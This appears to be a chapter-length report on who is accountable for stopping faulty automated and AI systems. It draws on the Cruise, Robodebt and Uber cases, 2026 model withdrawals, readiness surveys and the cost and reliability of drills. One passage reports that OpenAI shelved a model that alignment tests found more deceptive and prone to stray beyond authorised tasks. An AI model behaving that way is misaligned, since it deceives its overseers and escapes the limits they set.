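The kind of test matters as well as the choice of reviewer. A reviewer can easily soften a judgement about whether an argument is convincing, but has much less room to do so if the company has published a 30-minute limit for pausing a training run and the reviewer has to report how long pausing took.

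## Evidence from real failures and emergencies

Investigators of a real failure can often reconstruct hour by hour who knew what, using messages people wrote before they knew the outcome. In three well-documented failures of automated systems, involving a driverless taxi, a welfare scheme and a self-driving test car, people or organisations were formally answerable before anything went wrong.

### Cruise and the missing captain

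On 2 October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a company majority-owned by General Motors. The Cruise car ran over her and stopped. Its software had wrongly registered a side collision, so it pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet. Engineers hired by Cruise calculated that 8.8 seconds passed between first contact and the final stop. No manager could have intervened in that time, but managers could still decide afterwards what to tell regulators and whether to keep Cruise's other cars running.

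Cruise and General Motors hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine how Cruise had dealt with regulators. Cruise (2024) published the firm's report, which draws on 88 interviews and more than 205,000 documents.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9:29 pm | The car hits the pedestrian |
| By 10:30 pm | Cruise's support staff are at the scene. A contractor photographs a trail of blood along the car's path |
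| 2:14 am | The full video becomes available, but no employee receives a notification |
| 3:45 am | Matt Wood, an engineering director, posts in a chat channel with 77 staff that the car moved after the collision. He tells a colleague he believes the pedestrian was underneath |
| 6:25 am | The chief operating officer messages six other senior leaders, including the chief executive |
| 6:45 am | Senior leaders discuss the dragging and decide not to correct what Cruise has told the press |
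| 10:30 am | Staff brief the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA. The video cuts out and nobody mentions the dragging |
| 11:30 am | Staff brief California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). Again, nobody mentions the dragging |
| 12:40 pm | Engineers ask whether to ground the fleet. The chief executive and chief operating officer decide against it |
| 24 October | The DMV suspends Cruise's permits for driverless cars |

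More than 100 employees had received the information before these briefings. But the chief legal officer, who sat with the DMV's director during the 11:30 meeting, told investigators he had not known about the dragging when he went in. The meeting took place 14 hours after the collision and almost eight hours after Wood's message.

Others in the briefings did know. Preparation notes for the NHTSA meeting describe the car's movement as the "Biggest issue candidly". Staff planned to play the full video and answer questions about it, but when the connection failed, nobody described what the regulators had missed.

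Cruise held the permits, so it was formally answerable to the DMV. Quinn Emanuel concluded that the company had "no captain of the ship", because no person or team had taken responsibility for giving regulators all the facts. Cruise had a playbook for serious incidents that included an incident commander, but one interviewee said staff "aborted" it because it took too much manual work. A paralegal had primary responsibility for the written reports to NHTSA. He did not know that the car had dragged the pedestrian when he filed the first one, and a week later he reported that there were no updates.

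The accountable person was therefore not identifiable, at least for disclosure, and the chief legal officer was not told in time. The two executives with the authority to ground the fleet considered doing so about 15 hours after the collision, but judged that the evidence did not justify it, given the cars' overall safety record. The chief executive reportedly called the accident an extremely rare event. It was Cruise's first pedestrian injury in over five million miles, so a repeat within days was unlikely. But the engineers had raised a different concern, that the cars could not reliably detect a person underneath them.

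Cruise also struggled to explain its conduct afterwards. Its security analysts searched Wood's computer but could not establish which version of the video he had shown the DMV. DMV officials maintained that they had not seen the dragging.

A drill that measured only how fast Cruise could assemble its staff would have missed these failures, since the company sent an emergency alert within 20 minutes. A simulation with someone playing the regulator would have been more useful, particularly if the facilitator had made the video freeze and noted whether anyone described the part that didn't play. A proof drill on an earlier collision might have shown that the full video could go unnoticed for hours, as it did that night from 2:14 until 6:28.

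Quinn Emanuel, which worked for the company and did not interview any regulators, concluded that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead them. But in November 2024, Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. It agreed to pay a $500,000 fine, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California). The law firm's timeline, which rests largely on dated messages, is therefore more reliable than its assessment of motives.

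### Robodebt and the warning that came first

At Cruise, crucial information took hours to reach senior leaders. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, officials had a legal warning before the scheme began, but it still ran for more than four years. Robodebt used an automated calculation rather than a system that learns from data, but it raises the same questions about who must act on a warning.

The scheme looked for welfare recipients who had under-reported their earnings. It took a person's annual income from tax records, divided it evenly across 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. If someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, lost the job and honestly claimed benefits for the second half, averaging would assign A$1,000 of income to each fortnight, including the 13 in which the person earned nothing. Recipients who could not disprove the result received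 a demand for repayment.

In 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that the income averaging proposed for the robodebt scheme might not be consistent with the law. According to *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023), an assistant director at the Department of Human Services, which developed the scheme, was concerned that nobody had tested the proposal with policy, legal or outside experts, and her director agreed but felt he had no time. A Cabinet committee approved the scheme in March 2015. The document before it did not mention averaging or the legal problem.

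The Robodebt scheme was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government continued it until November 2019, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024). In September 2019, the Solicitor-General had advised that aspects of the averaging were unlawful. The government later cancelled the demands based on averaging and repaid the money collected through them.

A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, judged Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" in its *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (July 2023). Prime Minister Albanese quoted the passage in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

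Ministers and the heads of the two departments were formally answerable for the scheme and easy to identify. Kathryn Campbell headed Human Services when it developed the proposal. According to InQueensland (2023), the Royal Commission concluded that she knew the proposal was misleading but stayed silent, knowing that the minister wanted the scheme and that the savings depended on averaging.

The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which published its findings in *Operation Myrtleford* (2026). The anti-corruption commission found that Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, had engaged in serious corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading Social Services officials while the Cabinet proposal was being prepared. It made the same finding about Serena Wilson, a former deputy secretary at Social Services, for intentionally misleading the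 Commonwealth Ombudsman in 2017. It found that the other four, including Campbell and the former minister, Scott Morrison, had not engaged in corrupt conduct as the law defines it.

The first condition that failed was informing the decision-makers in time. The warning had to pass through officials who wanted the scheme to go ahead, and it never reached the Cabinet committee. The second was answerability. The Ombudsman was the kind of forum that should check an official's explanation, but in April 2017 it decided that the scheme was operating consistently with the law. Human Services had paused the scheme in January to fix operational problems, and it then resumed.

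People in the two departments could reach one another easily, so a contact drill would have found nothing wrong. A tabletop exercise might not have helped either, since almost any official taking part would agree that Cabinet must hear about adverse legal advice. The most promising test was re-performance, in which an auditor could have recalculated 100 debts from payslips. If averaging had produced the wrong amount in just one debt in 20, the auditor would have had a 99% chance of finding at least one error.

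An auditor could also have compared the legal advice with the proposal to Cabinet, but officials can mislead whoever is checking. According to the Royal Commission, officials gave the Ombudsman the 2014 advice and falsely said it concerned a different proposal. They deliberately withheld the instructions to the lawyers, which would have revealed this. An auditor should therefore ask for the instructions as well as the advice, and speak to the lawyers without their managers present.

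Holding individuals to account took much longer than stopping the scheme. The anti-corruption findings came in March 2026, about 11 years after the Cabinet decision. The commission did not refer Withnell or Wilson for prosecution because it did not have enough admissible evidence, and criminal courts cannot use key admissions from its investigation. Rules like this can help an inquiry get fuller answers, but they make it harder for a court to impose consequences.

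### Uber and the moral crumple zone

On 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was supposed to watch the road and take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US transport accidents, found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but that the software never identified her as a pedestrian. Uber had also programmed the car to wait one second before responding to an emergency, to reduce false alarms.

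The NTSB concluded that the probable cause of the crash was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone. It added that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It said the contributing factors included Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks, ineffective supervision of drivers and lack of adequate measures against complacency. A few months before the crash, Uber had gone from two people in each test car to one.

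In March 2019, an Arizona prosecutor said there was no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. A grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Prosecutors charged no one else over the crash.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when a complex automated system fails, blame can fall on a human operator who had limited control over it. She compares this operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, because the operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the company behind it. Her main examples are the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France flight 447. In both, operators had to deal with confusing information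 from automated equipment.

Her argument fits the Uber case only in part. Vasquez had a steering wheel, a brake and a duty to watch the road, so she had much more control than the term might suggest. But she did not decide how long the software should wait, how many people should be in the car or how closely supervisors should check on drivers. People watching a system that rarely requires them to act often stop paying attention, and Uber could have planned for that. So Vasquez's guilt does not establish who should have been accountable for the test programme.

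Vasquez, the operator, was identifiable and authorised to stop the car, but she was not paying enough attention to judge when to do so. In the programme as a whole, the failure was with managers, who lacked good information about whether drivers were watching the road. Uber could have got that information from an operating test, because it had cameras facing its drivers. If a driver used a phone during one shift in three, a supervisor who reviewed ten of that driver's shifts at random would have a 98% chance of seeing it at least once. Uber could also have steered a car towards a dummy on a closed track late in a shift and timed the driver's response.

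Named accountability can create a moral crumple zone if an organisation gives someone the title without the power to change the decisions behind an outcome. Before accepting the role, the head of complaints at the hypothetical bank could list the decisions she might have to answer for, such as the choice of supplier or the number of reviewers, and ask which of them she could change. Cruise's paralegal could have changed few such decisions, and the investigators blamed the lawyers who should have supervised him.

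### Two stops at AI developers in 2026

Two events at AI developers in 2026 involved successful stops. In one, the US Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Anthropic restored them on 1 July.

The government made this decision, so the withdrawal is weak evidence about anyone at Anthropic. It shows that the company could take models out of service after release, but not whether the Responsible Scaling Officer could have ordered this, which Anthropic's published policy also leaves unclear. Neither the name of the person who gave the internal order nor the time between the government's order and the withdrawn models' last answer appears to be public.

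OpenAI's case was closer to an internal use of stop authority. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

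Holding back a finished model presumably costs money and helps rivals, so the decision is some evidence that OpenAI will put a safety result ahead of a launch date. The company does not appear to have disclosed whether the chief executive or a designated person made the decision, or how long it took after the tests. Holding back a model that nobody is using is also easier than withdrawing one that customers depend on.

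Neither event counts as a passed test, because there is no public time limit for judging either stop. Each company could make its case more informative by publishing when staff first raised the concern, who made the decision, when that person heard about the concern, and when the stop took effect. OpenAI could also say whether anyone senior argued for releasing the model anyway.

### What companies do after an incident

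Detailed inquiries cover very few failures. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, March 2026, since revised) covers far more. It classifies how companies, courts, regulators and others reportedly responded to AI incidents, using 9,705 entries from three public databases, with one news article representing each entry.

The researchers first had the language model GPT-5-mini extract every action that someone took in response to the incident. It found none in 2,803 articles. The model then sorted the rest into 32 types of response, with up to five labels per entry. A formatting problem removed nine entries, which left 6,893. Of the 32 types, 23 came from an existing list and the researchers added nine, including one for denial and defensive behaviour. That type covers companies that reject responsibility, deny that harm occurred, refuse to fix the problem,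 or avoid the issue through silence or delay.

Of the 23,994 labels, 288 (1.2%) were for avoidance and denial. Each type could appear only once per entry, so about 4% of the classified entries had this label. Investigations of incidents were the most common type, appearing in about a third of entries. Restrictions on a system or its use appeared in between a fifth and a quarter of entries, depending on the database.

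The low figure for denial may understate how often companies avoid admitting their failures. Popchanovska and colleagues point out that journalists can report an explicit denial but seldom write about a company that stays silent. The method also misses denials that come to light later, because it uses only one article per entry, often the first. Early articles about the Cruise accident, for example, repeated the company's claim that the car had stopped immediately, so a researcher who read one of them would have found nothing to label as denial.

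Some of the 288 labels are doubtful in the other direction. One concerns an executive who told a protester, "I heard your protest, thank you." The model had only the names of the 32 types, not their definitions. The same incident can also appear in more than one database.

The researchers checked both stages. In a sample of 100 articles, a second AI model judged that 87% of the extracted statements were faithful to the source. Two people then labelled 300 entries without seeing the labelling model's choices. Their labels overlapped by 66%, measured as the labels they shared divided by all the labels either used. The labelling model's overlap with each of them was 76% and 81%, so it was about as consistent as a person. This agreement does not show that the labels are correct, because the two people, like the model, worked without definitions.

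The databases' labels record the type of response but not who ordered it or how long it took, which is the main gap for named accountability. An announced investigation gets the same label whether or not it ever finishes. If the databases added when the first internal warning was given and when any restriction was imposed, researchers could start to compare how quickly organisations stop faulty systems. Companies would have to disclose the time of the first internal warning, and few do so voluntarily.

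### Hindsight and missing successes

People who know how an event turned out tend to think the outcome was easier to foresee than it was. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed this in experiments in the 1970s. Participants who learned the outcome of a historical event rated that outcome as more likely than other participants did, even when he asked them to ignore what they knew.

Investigators face a similar problem with warnings. Suppose a government runs 1,000 projects and ten fail badly. Staff had raised serious doubts about nine of those ten, but also about 99 of the 990 that turned out well. The managers therefore had 108 warnings to consider, only one in 12 of which came before a failure. An inquiry that examined only the failures would find that nine out of ten came with a warning, which would make the managers look reckless.

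This is a reason for caution, but it does not excuse what happened in these cases. The lawyers' advice on Robodebt was specific, and officials could have resolved the doubt by seeking a further opinion before the launch. Cruise staff described the dragging as the biggest issue before they met NHTSA. Records made at the time are the best protection against hindsight. An organisation can also give reviewers the file on a past decision as it stood on the day of the decision, mixed with files from successful projects, and ask which warnings they would have escalated.

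Inquiries also distort the evidence because they study failures, not the faults that someone stopped in time. Imagine 100 dangerous faults at companies with a named owner for each system, and another 100 at companies without named owners. The first group stops 90 before the public notices, and the second stops 30. The public then learns of 80 failures, including ten in which a named owner failed to stop the system. Someone who read only the inquiries might conclude that naming an owner achieves nothing, although in this example the companies with named owners stopped three times as many faults.

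Inquiries are therefore good evidence of how accountability breaks down, but not of how often it does. They are also too expensive to be common. The Robodebt Royal Commission held 303 hours of hearings with 115 witnesses and received more than 958,000 documents. Nobody would commission an inquiry of that size into a model that a manager switched off before it hurt anyone. Popchanovska and colleagues note that companies usually record engineering fixes and internal decisions in unpublished documents. The two stops in 2026 became public partly because one involved the government and the other involved a famous company's planned release.

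Successful stops are also hard to recognise. If the head of complaints suspends the model and no customer comes to harm, she may have prevented a disaster or reacted to a false alarm. To find out, someone has to reread the complaints the model had sorted and check whether the fault was real.

Organisations could correct some of this imbalance by keeping a short record of every stop, including those that prove unnecessary. For each stop, the bank could write one line saying who noticed the problem, when the accountable person heard about it, when the model stopped and what the later check found. The bank should also record any request for a stop that the accountable person refused, because an inquiry would look for those decisions first.

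## How many organisations test, and what it costs

The survey behind the June 2026 American Banker article *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* (Crosman, 2026) did not ask whether US banks had a way to stop a faulty AI model or report its failure to regulators. The 72% figure comes from that survey, which was conducted by Wolters Kluwer, a company that sells compliance software and services.

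### The 72% figure

Wolters Kluwer's *AI Risk and Governance Index* (2026) is based on answers from 230 US banking professionals in April 2026, at institutions ranging from small community banks to some of the largest. When asked in which area of AI incident response their institution was least prepared, about 38% chose reporting AI failures to regulators and 34% chose kill-switch protocols. The other 28% chose either putting things right for customers or preparing for attacks.

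These four answers account for every response, so even a bank that was excellent at all four tasks had to name its weakest. If every bank had answered at random, about half would have picked one of the two answers in the headline. But a bank that could neither stop a model nor report a failure could pick only one of those two answers. The share of banks that lack a kill switch, a reporting process or both could therefore be far above or below 72%.

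The mistake in the headline began with the press release from Wolters Kluwer (2026), which said that 34.35% of respondents had reported that kill-switch protocols "aren't in place". Corporate Compliance Insights correctly described the result as the two areas in which respondents felt least prepared. Wolters Kluwer sells compliance services and benefits from the more alarming version, though that does not mean it distorted the answers. The survey does suggest that bankers worry more about stopping a model and explaining its failure than about the other two tasks.

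### Owners, rehearsals and stops

Surveys with more direct questions also find gaps. In 2024, 84% of UK financial firms told the Bank of England and the FCA that they had an accountable person for their AI framework, according to Lewis Silkin's *FCA and Bank of England release insights on use of AI* (2024). But most firms reported three or more accountable people or bodies, so staff may not know which one to tell about a fault.

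The Bank of England and FCA repeated the survey in *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). Of the 196 firms that took part, 105 completed the full version. Among those, 94% had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring and around half reported periodic reviews, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). Four in five had deployed AI agents, though only 2% had given any of them broad autonomy.

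AI governance is less common across business as a whole. Only 24% of more than 850 business leaders in eight countries said in 2025 that they had an AI governance programme, according to BSI's *The rise of AI accountability* (2026). BSI, which sells certification and training, found little evidence that organisations consistently have clear owners for AI. It also cites a separate dataset of 3,000 companies, in which 40% had board or committee oversight of AI but only 12% had policies for human oversight of AI systems.

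Few organisations rehearse AI incidents. ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security specialists, surveyed more than 1,800 security professionals for a report published in September 2026. *Adopted, Not Rehearsed* (Hinton, 2026) reported that 64% said their organisations had run no exercise for an AI incident, 17% included AI in broader cyber exercises, and 8% ran AI exercises regularly. Almost half said their organisation had no playbook for AI incidents or that they did not know whether it had one.

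Among the 494 European respondents, a higher share, 71%, reported no exercises, but *AI Incident Response Readiness Lags Behind AI Adoption, ISACA Finds* (Mascellino, 2026) gave that figure for organisations in general. If the global total includes the European respondents, the figure for everyone else is roughly 61%. The exercises covered scenarios such as leaked data, AI-assisted fraud and misuse by employees, so even the 8% may never have rehearsed a routine update that goes wrong.

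In a separate poll of more than 3,400 professionals, ISACA (2026) found that 56% did not know how quickly their organisation could halt an AI system after a security incident, 32% believed it could do so within 60 minutes, and 7% thought it would take longer. One in five did not know who would be responsible if an AI system caused harm. The full results, in ISACA's *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026), show that 39% did not know whether their organisation had a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI.

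### Why self-reports overstate readiness

People who say they could stop a system within an hour are usually describing a plan. The hypothetical bank's IT manager had written out the shutdown steps, so before the drill he would honestly have given that answer in ISACA's poll. In the drill, staff took 95 minutes just to carry out the order. A better survey question would be "When did you last stop this system, and how many minutes did it take?"

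Executives also cannot report problems that nobody told them about. *AI incidents reach senior leaders while governance changes lag, IBM survey finds* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a survey of 3,221 executives in Europe and the Gulf. Four in five said an AI incident had reached their board or senior leaders in the past year, and 40% of that group said their organisation had changed its AI governance in response. The survey shows that some warnings reach senior leaders, but not how long they took or how many never arrived.

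Survey results also depend on which firms answer. A firm with poor records may not complete a long questionnaire, and firms are reluctant to admit weaknesses to their own regulator. The UK regulators cautioned that their results describe only the firms that took part. A firm can also truthfully report a policy that its staff do not follow. Law360 reported that the FCA found failings at more than 200 firms, which is therefore compatible with 94% of firms having policies.

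Insurers have the same problem. Hinton points out that they ask whether applicants have tested their incident plans, but a company can answer yes without having rehearsed an AI failure.

Some surveys may make organisations look less prepared than they are. A security analyst who does not know how to stop a model may have a colleague who does. ISACA sells AI credentials, so it benefits if people think they lack AI skills. The consultancy Grant Thornton (2026) found that banks were more likely than any other industry it surveyed to say their AI controls were untested. Banks may test less, but years of supervision may also have made them stricter about what counts as a test.

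### A year of tests in staff hours

Cost may be one reason organisations do not test. The hypothetical bank can estimate the cost of testing one model for a year by assuming that its own staff cost £50 an hour and an outside auditor costs £150 an hour.

- The tabletop exercise takes ten people one hour. Preparation takes another 12 hours and the write-up four.
- Each quarterly contact drill takes the internal auditor three hours, including the write-up. The person who makes the call and the person who answers it spend an hour each.
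- The yearly shutdown drill takes 16 hours to plan, 12 to rehearse on a copy, 12 to run and six to write up. Seven people also spend two hours each preparing to sort complaints by hand and then doing it while the model is off for an hour.
- For the outside audit, two auditors work 40 hours a week for three weeks, and the bank's staff spend 60 hours answering questions and finding records.

| Test | Bank staff hours a year | Cost a year |
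|---|---|---|
| One tabletop exercise | 26 | £1,300 |
| Four contact drills | 20 | £1,000 |
| One shutdown drill | 60 | £3,000 |
| One outside audit | 60 | £39,000 |
| Total | 166 | £44,300 |

The first three tests together take 106 hours, or about 6% of one full-time employee's year. The audit accounts for 88% of the total cost. Public audits can cost much more. The Australian audit of the tax office cost about A$890,000, but it examined a whole agency.

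The bank should run a contact drill before it hires auditors, because a drill costs only £250 and can show whether the model's owner has left, while an audit costs £36,000. The audit is still worth considering once the bank has fixed the obvious faults, because outsiders may notice things that staff overlook or would rather not report.

Whether the tests are worth the money depends on what a failure would cost. Suppose that stopping the model too late would cost the bank £500,000 in compensation, legal fees and extra work. The three internal tests would pay for themselves if they reduced the chance of this happening by just over one percentage point a year. The audit alone would have to reduce it by almost eight points. Neither figure includes the harm to a customer whose safety complaint went unread. Preventing that harm is a better reason to test than saving the bank money.

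Service lost during a test can add to its cost. Seven people sorting complaints can keep up with the bank's usual 200 an hour, but if only five turned up, 50 complaints would be waiting when the model came back on. A lender that earns £10,000 an hour from loans its model approves could lose more in an hour's shutdown than the bank spends on all three internal tests. In the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), some members questioned whether kill switches could unintentionally disrupt critical functions. A badly run test can cost even more, as Knight Capital's disaster recovery test did.

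The staff time needed also grows with the number of models. Running all three internal tests on 40 models would take 4,240 hours a year, the work of about two and a half full-time employees. The bank could instead pick models at random for contact drills, cover several models that share an owner in one tabletop exercise, and limit yearly shutdown drills to models that could seriously hurt people.

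### Findings that can end up in court

A written report finding that nobody could stop the model is useful to the bank, but it would also help a customer who sues. Courts in England and the US can generally require the parties in a lawsuit to hand over relevant documents, including embarrassing ones. A report is most damaging when it identified a fault a year before someone was hurt and the bank did not fix the fault.

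Lawyers may suggest commissioning the report themselves, so that legal privilege, the rule that protects confidential legal advice, might cover it. This does not always work. In 2020, a US federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security firm's report on a data breach, although the firm had worked under the direction of outside lawyers. Lawyers may also restrict who can read a report to keep it privileged, so the IT operator who needs to fix a permission may never see the finding.

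Writing carefully and fixing the problem quickly protects the bank better. "The operator on duty could not suspend the live model; IT gave her permission on 4 March" is accurate and records the repair. "Our controls are a disaster" is vague and would sound terrible in court. If a repair will take months, the report should say what the bank is doing in the meantime, such as sending every safety complaint to a person. The bank should take legal advice before its first exercise, but it should not avoid tests to avoid records, because a claimant could equally ask why it had never checked whether anyone could stop the model.

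### Time, alarms and trust

Executives' time costs more than the £50 average suggests. If the ten people at the tabletop exercise were executives who cost £300 an hour, their attendance alone would come to £3,000 instead of £500. To save money, the bank would do better to leave out senior colleagues who have no decision to make than to send a deputy for the accountable executive, because the exercise would then test the deputy.

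Frequent drills can also cause alarm fatigue, in which people stop taking alerts seriously. If the bank runs four contact drills a year and has a real emergency every two years, eight of every nine emergency calls will be drills. The person who answers may assume the real call is a drill too. Starting every drill call with "this is a drill" helps, because a call that starts any other way is real. The bank should also avoid adding drills just to make its statistics look better.

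Unannounced tests can damage trust, particularly if managers use them to catch people out. An employee who is woken at two in the morning and then criticised for answering slowly may resent the next call, or look for a job without night duty. The bank should tell staff in advance that it runs such drills, give time off to anyone it wakes, and tell them afterwards what it fixed as a result. It should also call its directors at night, so that the calls don't fall only on junior staff.

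### What small organisations can do

Small organisations are less likely to have formal arrangements. In BSI's survey, 16% of small and medium-sized businesses had an AI governance programme, compared with 34% of large ones. But small organisations need less formality, because in an office of 12 people a warning can reach the owner in seconds if the owner is in the room. Their weak points are more likely to be a missing deputy and a supplier who does not answer the phone.

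A dental practice with 12 staff might use an AI receptionist to book appointments and pick out urgent calls. The practice could do four things each year.

1. Spend an hour writing a card with the names of the owner and deputy, the supplier's emergency number and the steps for switching the system off.
2. Spend half an hour of a staff meeting discussing what would happen if the system booked a patient with a dangerous infection for the following month.
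3. Have the deputy switch the system off for 15 minutes at a quiet time, using only the card, while a colleague answers the phones.
4. Ask the supplier for the full record of one call from several months ago.

If the last two take an hour of staff time each, the total is nine hours, or £450 at the bank's hourly rate.

Organisations that already rehearse fires, power cuts or cyberattacks can add an AI failure to an existing exercise. ISACA recommends making AI part of existing incident response and training. Organisations that need a starting point can use the Australian tabletop kit or the Coalition for Secure AI's more specialised incident response framework, which the lawyer Hengesbaugh (2026) calls a useful resource in *Thought for the week*.

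Dealing with a supplier is easiest before signing the contract, because a small customer has little bargaining power and will have even less after something has gone wrong. At that stage, the practice can ask who answers the emergency number at night, how long the supplier keeps records, and whether it will give notice of updates.

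## Whether results from a test hold in a real emergency

Suppose the hypothetical bank passes every test for a year. The head of complaints answers each contact drill, and staff stop the model within the limit. They may still do worse when a real fault occurs, because people behave differently when they are being watched, have practised or have nothing to lose. A few passes also cannot rule out a high failure rate. Most research on these problems comes from hospitals, cockpits, nuclear control rooms and email security.

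### Inspection weeks in hospitals

The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, inspects them without announcing the date. *Under Scrutiny*, from Harvard Medical School, describes a 2017 study in which Michael Barnett and colleagues examined whether patients fared better while the inspectors were there. They used records from Medicare, the public insurance programme that mainly covers people over 65, for 1,984 hospitals between 2008 and 2012. About 245,000 patients entered hospital during inspection weeks and 1.46 million during the three weeks before or after.

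Of the patients admitted in inspection weeks, 7.03% died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% of those admitted in other weeks. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers estimated the gap at 0.12 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.22). If the inspections caused this gap, there were about 290 fewer deaths in those weeks. In major teaching hospitals, the adjusted gap was 0.38 percentage points.

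The patients in the two groups were similar, so better care during inspections is a plausible explanation. The researchers suggest that staff concentrated harder, but they could not tell what staff did differently. Infections, deaths after cardiac arrest and two measures of patient safety did not change significantly. The effect is small, but it appeared among professionals whose patients' lives were already at stake. An auditor's presence might have a larger effect on a reviewer who is rereading routine complaints.

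Keeping the date secret does not solve this problem, because staff know about the inspectors once they arrive. In the bank's contact drill, the head of complaints learns that the call is a drill only after she picks up, so observation has little effect on whether she answers but can affect everything she does next. An auditor can compare those later steps with records from ordinary weeks, such as how long staff took to act on real faults.

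### What simulated phishing teaches people

A test can also train the people who take it, which is welcome but makes their results a poor guide to how untested colleagues would perform. Many companies run simulated phishing tests, sending employees fake scam emails to see who clicks.

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports an eight-month trial with more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health. Employees were randomly assigned to groups, and the health system sent ten different fake emails. Those who clicked saw one of four kinds of training page or, in the control group, an error message.

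The trained groups clicked only 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. In relative terms, training lowered the odds of clicking by 9.5%. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, which may help explain the small effect. Click rates depended far more on the email's subject. In the control group, 1.6% clicked on a message about an Outlook password and 31% on one about holiday policy.

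The control group received the same fake emails, so the trial measured the effect of the training pages and not of the test itself. People who saw only an error message may also have become warier.

*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) reports a much larger improvement. Among more than 1,300 employees at 20 companies, the success rate of simulated phishing nearly halved within six months. A fall over time is convincing only if an untrained group received the same emails, because the later emails may have been easier to spot. Similarly, if the bank's second drill goes better than its first, the second may have been easier.

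Tests may make people more careless. Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, analysed 17 phishing campaigns involving 19,341 university employees. They estimate that clicking on one fake email, and seeing the training page that followed, raised the chance of clicking on the next by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. One possible reason is that people who clicked saw a friendly page and suffered no harm. The study was not a randomised trial, and most repeat clicking reflected lasting differences between people.

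The finding is still a warning for the bank, because a manager who misses a drill call and sees nothing happen may conclude that missed calls do not matter. The bank can avoid this without punishing her if it finds out why she missed the call and fixes the cause. Hydari and colleagues found that the effect largely disappeared when the training page both explained the emotions or mental shortcuts behind the mistake and gave clear instructions for reporting suspicious emails.

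### Rehearsed scripts and gaming

Practice can prepare people for an exercise but not for a real emergency. *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015) describes how Casner, Geven and Williams tested 18 active Boeing 747 pilots in a realistic simulator. All 18 responded correctly to emergencies that matched their training, but they often struggled or made critical errors when the same emergencies appeared in unfamiliar ways. Geven's explanation is that predictable drills give pilots no practice in recognising an emergency.

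Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017) tested the effect of surprise in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*. They put 20 airline pilots through the same simulated stall twice, once after a warning and once when the pilots expected a sensory illusion instead. Half had the surprise stall first. A pilot should begin the recovery by pushing the nose down, before any large turn or roll. Sixteen did so when they expected the stall, but only six did when it surprised them. Their average response time was 2.0 seconds with the warning and 4.1 seconds without it, partly because the researchers had distracted them with a question. All 20 still recovered without exceeding critical safety limits.

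The bank's staff could likewise become very good at handling one scenario, in which a safety complaint lands in the general service queue. They might not recognise a fault that removes the most alarming sentence from each complaint before a reviewer sees it.

Gaming differs from over-practising because it improves the organisation's result without improving its readiness. Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that software in its diesel cars detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Staff at a bank could game drills in a similar way. If the head of complaints knows that drills always fall on the first Sunday of the quarter, she can keep her phone beside her on those four nights and switch it off for the rest of the year. IT could put its best operator on duty for the shutdown drill.

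An auditor can distinguish gaming from honest preparation by checking whether the preparation is still in place the next day. For example, staff can still use written shutdown instructions after an extra operator brought in for the drill has gone home. Managers have less reason to game the test if the bank does not tie their bonuses to drill times.

### How much a run of passes proves

Even an honest, realistic test says little if the bank has run it only a few times. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of passing n independent drills in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

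p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Drills passed, with no failures | Upper bound on the failure rate | Time needed with quarterly drills |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 53% | 1 year |
| 12 | 22% | 3 years |
| 59 | 5% | Almost 15 years |

After a year with no failed drills, the bank still cannot rule out that staff would fail to reach the accountable person half the time. That figure is an upper bound, and the true rate may be far lower. A single failure in twelve drills raises the upper bound from about 22% to about 34%.

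The formula assumes that the drills are independent and that real incidents resemble them. If the same manager answers all twelve calls from the same desk, the bank has mostly tested one person in one place. If she leaves, or the bank changes supplier, the earlier passes may no longer apply and the count should start again. Running one drill on each of 59 models would be quicker, but it would measure the average failure rate across their owners, not the rate for any one owner.

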